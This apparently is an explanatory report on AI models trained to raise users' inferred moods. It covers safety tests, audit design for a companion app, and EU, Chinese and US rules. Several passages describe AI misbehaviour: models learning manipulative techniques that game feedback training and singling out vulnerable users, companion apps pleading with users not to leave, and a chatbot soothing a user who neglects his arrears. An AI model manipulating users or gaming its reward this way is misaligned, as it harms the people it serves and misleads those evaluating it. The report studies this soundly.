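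Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, though against a different baseline. In difficult conversations about reliance, they found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI. Given that disagreement, a score of 97.6% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's policy as OpenAI's grader applies it.

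A test built from old failures also provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder, partly because it found in 2025 that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, the company's tests before release typically use very long conversations seeded with past models' bad behaviour, and it relies on measurements after release to show how common a problem is among real users. OpenAI added simulated users to its testing later. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a reliance test for under-18s. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published the same month, presents a benchmark made with more than 80 licensed experts that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

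Anthropic focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes testing Claude on single messages, on longer simulated conversations, and on real conversations that an older model started and the new one has to continue. The last test is hard because a model tends to continue a conversation in the same manner. Anthropic's study of how Claude can weaken people's judgement comes closer to measuring effects on users, but it too relies on what people typed.

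Outsiders have begun to check such results. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better than older ones to someone in obvious crisis, but still sometimes respond poorly to role-play and creative writing about suicide. The study covered emergencies and did not examine dependence.

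Testing the whole product can reveal faults that a test of the model would miss. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies to 98.7% of OpenAI's self-harm tests for under-18s. But when testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent. The model may have replied acceptably each time, but the alert is separate software that OpenAI's score doesn't cover.

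These tests all assess replies or features, so they can miss how a model affects a user's life over time. For example, a model could decline to be anyone's only friend in every test conversation, yet calm the same user every evening while he never applies for housing support.

### Deciding what to measure

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI systems in a way that takes into account how a system and its user influence each other. Alignment usually means getting a system to do what people want, and it treats those wants as given. But over a long relationship, the system helps to shape what a person wants and how they judge whether it has met those wants.

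Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person. What someone wants now may harm them later, as when a man would rather chat with an AI than fill in a form. After months of advice from an AI companion, a person's choices may no longer be fully their own. And time with an AI may ease loneliness while crowding out other people. Kirk and colleagues connect these conflicts to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, which is the sense of belonging with others.

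Developers can use this to decide where to look, but not how to score what they find. An auditor can count how often someone sees friends, but autonomy is much harder to measure. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate changes of mind are difficult to tell from undue influence. They call for studies of real people instead of simulated ones, and for tools that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse if aware of them.

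IEEE 7010, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2020, is more practical. It's a recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing. Developers identify whom a system affects, choose indicators, collect data, use the results to improve the design, and repeat. The indicators cover twelve areas, including health, work, community and economic circumstances as well as feelings and life satisfaction. Partnership on AI's article favours ready-made indicators like these, because good ones take years to develop and product teams probably shouldn't invent their own. It also argues that the people affected should help choose them.

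A company that followed IEEE 7010 would at least notice if mood and arrears moved in different directions. But the practice is voluntary and has no pass mark, so a company can choose the indicators most likely to make it look good. Indicators also can't show what caused a change without something to compare them with.

### Auditing a companion app

Suppose a companion app asks its users to rate their mood from 0 to 10. After an update, the average rises from 6.0 to 6.6, an increase of 10%, and the company announces that its app makes people happier. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

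The auditors begin with who is answering. If the unhappiest 15% of users, with an average rating of 2.6, disliked the update and left, the average among the rest would be 6.6 without anyone's mood having changed:

0.85 × 6.6 + 0.15 × 2.6 = 6.0

They therefore need a control group. They recruit 6,000 new users and randomly give 2,000 the updated app, 2,000 the old version and 2,000 no app until the audit is over. They follow everyone, including people who stop using the app. Comparing the two versions shows what the update did, and comparing either with no app shows whether the product helps. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.06 points, so a true gain of 0.6 would be easy to detect.

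The auditors also need a measure of mood that the app can't access. A separate survey team texts people at random times to ask about their mood, so the app can't prepare them for the question. The company gets no results until the audit ends. If the company later uses the same survey to choose between versions of the app, the auditors will need a new one.

After three months the auditors end everyone's access and ask again four weeks later. They also check circumstances. At the start, each person named a problem they wanted to solve, and about 400 in each group named rent arrears. With their permission, the auditors ask their landlords whether they still owe anything. Here are three possible sets of results, each given as the difference between the updated app and the old one:

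| Measure | Real help | Affect engineering | Changed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood rating inside the app | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Mood asked by the survey team | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mood four weeks after access ends | +0.4 | 0 or below | 0 |
| Share of tenants who cleared their arrears | +12 points | 0 | 0 |

A rise in reported mood could have three explanations, and the company's own data would be the same under each. If the rise disappears when someone other than the company asks, the update has probably changed when the app asks or how people answer. If people feel better only while they have the app, and are still behind on rent, the app is soothing them. A mood that falls below the control group's after access ends would also suggest dependence. If rent arrears have fallen and the better mood lasts, the update has probably helped.

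Real results would be less clear. An app that keeps a housebound pensioner company may do her good only while she uses it, just as a friend's visits would help only while they continued. The hardest result to interpret is a lasting improvement in mood with no change in circumstances. The app could have relieved someone's depression, or it could have persuaded tenants to put up with damp homes. To tell which, the auditors would have to read the conversations, with permission, and ask people whether they would have agreed beforehand to what the app did.

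The app might also have changed how people use the scale, which would affect the survey team's results as well as the company's. To check, the auditors can ask users of the updated app and the other group to rate the same written description of a stranger's week. If users of the updated app rate it 5.5 and the others rate it 5.0, more generous scoring could explain the survey's entire gain of 0.5.

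A few people may still have been badly harmed without much change in the averages. If 2% of users are especially vulnerable, like those Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out, each group of 2,000 contains about 40 of them. With 40 people per group, the smallest effect the audit could reliably detect is about 0.63 standard deviations, or 1.3 points of mood. The auditors would do better to recruit 400 vulnerable people for each group, which would let them detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

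## What do laws and regulators require?

The audit described above would be voluntary. The laws that bear on emotional-state targets mostly cover narrower questions: whether a company may manipulate people or read their emotions, what it must tell them, what it must do if they mention suicide, and what it must prove before offering treatment. Most of these rules have applied for less than two years, and some changed in 2026.

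To test all of these rules on one product, suppose a company infers users' moods from what they type to its general-purpose chatbot and trains the model to raise those moods. The company doesn't market the chatbot as a companion or a therapist. The man who is behind on his rent talks to it most evenings.

### Words, voices and typing rhythm

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets it. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators are likely to start from them.

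On this interpretation, the ban doesn't cover sentiment analysis of text. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or how they move, speak or type. An employer therefore may not infer from a worker's typing rhythm that she is miserable, but the ban doesn't stop it from running her emails through a sentiment classifier. The distinction has little to do with accuracy, since software often misjudges emotion in text too.

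The ban draws other distinctions that are just as fine. It bars a call centre from tracking anger in its agents' voices but not in its customers'. Inferring that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting her smile does not. A door camera like the one at Canon's subsidiary in Beijing might therefore escape the ban if it opened the door for any smile and inferred nothing about the employee's mood, though data-protection law could still forbid the camera.

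The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, for instance around hazardous chemicals, but may not use the data to judge anyone's performance. A tool that helps autistic employees understand their colleagues' emotions is also legal. General stress monitoring and systems meant to detect burnout or depression among staff are illegal. The ban therefore applies even to well-meant wellbeing programmes if they rely on voices, faces or heartbeats.

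Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", so it must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from signals such as heart rate and suggests ways to improve it. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. Companion apps that work through language are not specifically high-risk, but may be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

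These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

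The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies in every setting, whatever kind of data a system uses. An authority must show that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also show that these techniques appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person decided differently as a result, and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

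The ban can apply even if the company doesn't intend any of this. The European Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, as happened with the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study. This is the closest EU policy comes to the problem of emotional-state targets. But the ban should not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

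The guidelines describe one companion app that may fall under the ban because it uses emotional cues in a way that makes users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. Another app is designed to seem human and respond to emotion, which makes it more appealing and keeps users more engaged. It is legal as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Even a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is acceptable, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is lasting.

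So the outcome depends mostly on harm. Suppose the chatbot soothes the man every night, he never applies for housing support, and he loses his flat. Losing his flat is a significant harm, and he told the chatbot about his arrears, so the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known the cause of his trouble. But a breathing exercise is neither manipulative nor deceptive, and an authority would also have to show that he would otherwise have applied. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot had told him that his landlord couldn't evict him.

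A related provision bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. To enforce this ban, the authority doesn't have to show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission thinks over-indebtedness may qualify as such a situation, which could help the man if his debts were large enough. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break the general ban on manipulation.

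Authorities will normally assess how a system affects an average member of the group it targets. That would be a poor test for a model that treats 98% of its users well and singles out the other 2% for manipulation. The guidelines let authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised, but authorities would still have to find those individuals. A company that breaks any of these bans can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

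### China and emotional dependence

China's rules start from the relationship between the user and the product. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on AI that imitates people. The draft rules covered services for the public in mainland China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says they focus on systems designed to mimic human personality, thinking and ways of communicating.

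The draft would have barred providers from designing systems with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or inducing dependence. This comes unusually close to regulating a system's purpose. Providers would also have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. In tests by De Freitas and colleagues, some companion apps sent messages pleading with users to stay, which would probably have conflicted with the rule on leaving.

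The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. European law treats reading a person's emotions as a risk to that person, whereas the Chinese draft treated failing to read them as the greater risk. Both concerns are reasonable. A provider can't help a despairing user without noticing the despair, but once it has a running score for every user's emotions, it has most of what it needs to train on them.

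Five government departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of human-like AI services. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) says the rules cover "continuous emotional interactions" and stresses the limits for children. Services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits.

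A separate set of Chinese rules, issued in March 2026, could matter more for training. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and conduct reviews. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. Reviewers could ask what a model is rewarded for, which a regulator would not learn by looking only at the finished product's replies.

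### Notices and crisis plans

Most of the other duties concern what companies tell people. Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU that use emotion recognition have had to inform everyone exposed to it, including children, by the time they are first exposed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a message shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty also applies if the company analyses recordings later. Some police work is exempt.

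The notice has to disclose that the system is operating, but not its purpose. A player could learn that a game reads her face without learning that the company will use her frustration to decide when to offer her a purchase. However, EU data-protection law requires companies to explain their purposes, and the European Commission suggests that they can put both kinds of information in one place. An otherwise illegal use remains illegal even if the company gives notice.

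The AI Act's definition leaves out text, so this provision doesn't require our chatbot's maker to tell users that the chatbot infers their moods from their messages. The maker does have a separate duty to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

American states have focused on the same kind of disclosure and on suicide prevention. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

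SB 243 leaves enforcement partly to users by letting people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warns operators that damages could be steep. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the software got better at detecting distress.

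According to BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots*, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive engagement. The legislature dropped this provision, which was the closest to how companies optimise their products, before passing the law. The enacted law mostly concerns notices and emergencies.

New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. They also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. The definition of a companion includes remembering earlier conversations, sustaining a dialogue about personal matters and asking unprompted questions about emotions. An assistant that interrupts a chat to ask for a mood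 rating, as Replika does, meets the last of these criteria. A product that openly asks about mood could therefore come closer to the definition than one that infers it in secret.

These notices are easy to provide, and the crisis protocols may save lives. But knowing that a companion is a machine doesn't prevent attachment. Participants in the Oxford trial knew they were talking to an AI but still became sadder about having to stop over the month.

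### Who may offer therapy?

Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. Nevada has passed similar limits, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires disclosure and restricts how they use people's data.

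Illinois law restricts who may provide therapy, regardless of whether the treatment works, so a chatbot that reduced depression in a well-run trial could still be illegal there as a therapist. The main American body that asks for proof of benefit is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Its authority over a product depends largely on what the maker claims. Software offered as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but the FDA has generally left alone low-risk apps marketed only for relaxation or help with everyday stress.

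In November 2025 the agency asked a committee of outside advisers how it should judge mental-health devices based on generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised. The committee first discussed a hypothetical language model that delivers therapy to adults with major depression on a doctor's prescription, and then versions for people without a prescription, people with several conditions, and children.

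The agency also raised the choice of outcomes and comparators, which can affect a trial's result. A waiting list is the easiest comparator to beat. A sham app, which looks like a treatment but lacks the part that is supposed to work, is stricter. Trials of Rejoyn, a depression app that the FDA cleared in 2024 and that doesn't use generative AI, included one. A sham chatbot is harder to design because any fluent conversation may help, as ordinary ChatGPT seemed to in the ChatMind trial.

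A PHQ-9 score would show whether a patient's symptoms had eased, but a regulator that wanted to rule out affect engineering would need more evidence, such as measures of daily functioning, follow-up after patients lose access to the device, and data on dependence. Symptom relief is a legitimate medical benefit in itself, so the FDA would have no reason to require that patients' circumstances, such as their finances, also improve.

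### Which rules reach the chatbot?

| What the rule controls | Rule | Does it reach a general chatbot trained on mood inferred from text? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emotions | EU limits on emotion recognition | No, unless it also uses voice, face or typing rhythm |
| Manipulating people | EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Only if significant harm is likely and the other conditions hold |
| Manipulating people | China's measures on human-like AI | Probably, if it offers continuous emotional interaction |
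| Disclosure | EU duty to reveal that a system is an AI | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| Disclosure and crisis response | California and New York laws | Probably, if people can use it as a companion |
| Who gives treatment | Illinois law | Only if the company offers therapy |
| Proof of benefit | FDA rules on medical devices | Only if the company claims that it treats an illness |

The legal duties depend more on the system's input than on its target. If the company adds a voice mode and infers mood from users' tone, it must tell European users about the emotion recognition and, from December 2027, meet the high-risk requirements, even if the reward stays the same. If it then finds that words predict mood nearly as well as tone does, it can drop the voice analysis and avoid both duties while still training the model to raise the score.

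Which rules apply also depends on how the company describes its product. A company that calls its product a general assistant avoids FDA oversight and probably the Illinois law, even if thousands of people use it for the purposes those rules cover. California's definition is harder to avoid because it is based on what the chatbot can do, and a model trained to improve people's moods will probably be good at meeting their social needs.

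In Europe, data-protection law may be the law most likely to reveal a system's emotional-state target to users. An inferred mood is information about an identifiable person, so the company needs a legal basis for using it and must explain the purpose. Most users might see only a sentence about "improving our services", but a regulator could ask for more detail.

### Too broad, or too narrow?

Companies object that broad definitions will deprive people of useful support. While SB 243 was still a bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argued that it could cover general assistants, banking bots that help customers manage stress, and study programs that encourage students to persist. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* explains that the final law excludes chatbots used solely for purposes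 such as customer service, productivity or research. This exclusion leaves much of the problem in place, because a study program that cheers up a discouraged student isn't used solely for productivity.

This objection has more force against Illinois's law than California's, because the cost of complying with California's is modest. Therapists are scarce, and some patients would do better with a chatbot than with nothing. A cautious company might also instruct its model to avoid discussing feelings and to give every unhappy user a telephone number. For someone lying awake at two in the morning, that could be worse than a breathing exercise. But staff in the Therabot trial had to step in over safety concerns, which is a reason to keep a clinician involved.

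Others can object that the rules miss the source of the problem. Apart from the design goals in the Chinese draft, none of the rules in the table directly limits what a developer may train a model to maximise. A company can publish a crisis protocol, remind users every three hours that they are talking to software, and still reward the model for every soothing reply. The rules also mostly apply to extreme cases, while the most likely failure is a user who feels a little better each night but does nothing about a practical problem such as paying the rent.

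Banning emotional-state targets outright would be difficult. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several signals at once, and a regulator would have to decide how much weight on users' approval was too much. A ban on mood rewards would also miss models that become soothing for other reasons, such as those Ibrahim and colleagues trained only to write warmly. And it could stop a developer from building a good treatment for depression, where a better mood is part of the aim.

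A disclosure rule would be easier to write. It could require companies to tell a regulator when they use inferred mood to train a model or to choose which version to release, and to report at least one outcome that the model can't influence by talking. The regulator wouldn't have to decide in advance whether the target was harmful. It could compare the company's mood scores with, say, a survey run by someone else, and investigate if only the mood scores rose. The rule would cost small developers more than large ones, and it would work only if the regulator had staff who could interpret the results.

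### Fines and inquiries so far

European regulators began punishing the misuse of emotional data before the AI Act existed. In 2022 Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000. The bank had used software to analyse recorded customer-service calls for signs of emotion and help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back, without properly informing the callers. Under the AI Act's guidelines, a bank may still analyse customers' voices but must now tell them it is doing so.

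In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. More than two years later, in 2025, it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked their ages.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, especially harm to children. The agency used its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. But the companies must answer, and their answers about making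 money from engagement can reveal a target that notices to users would not mention.
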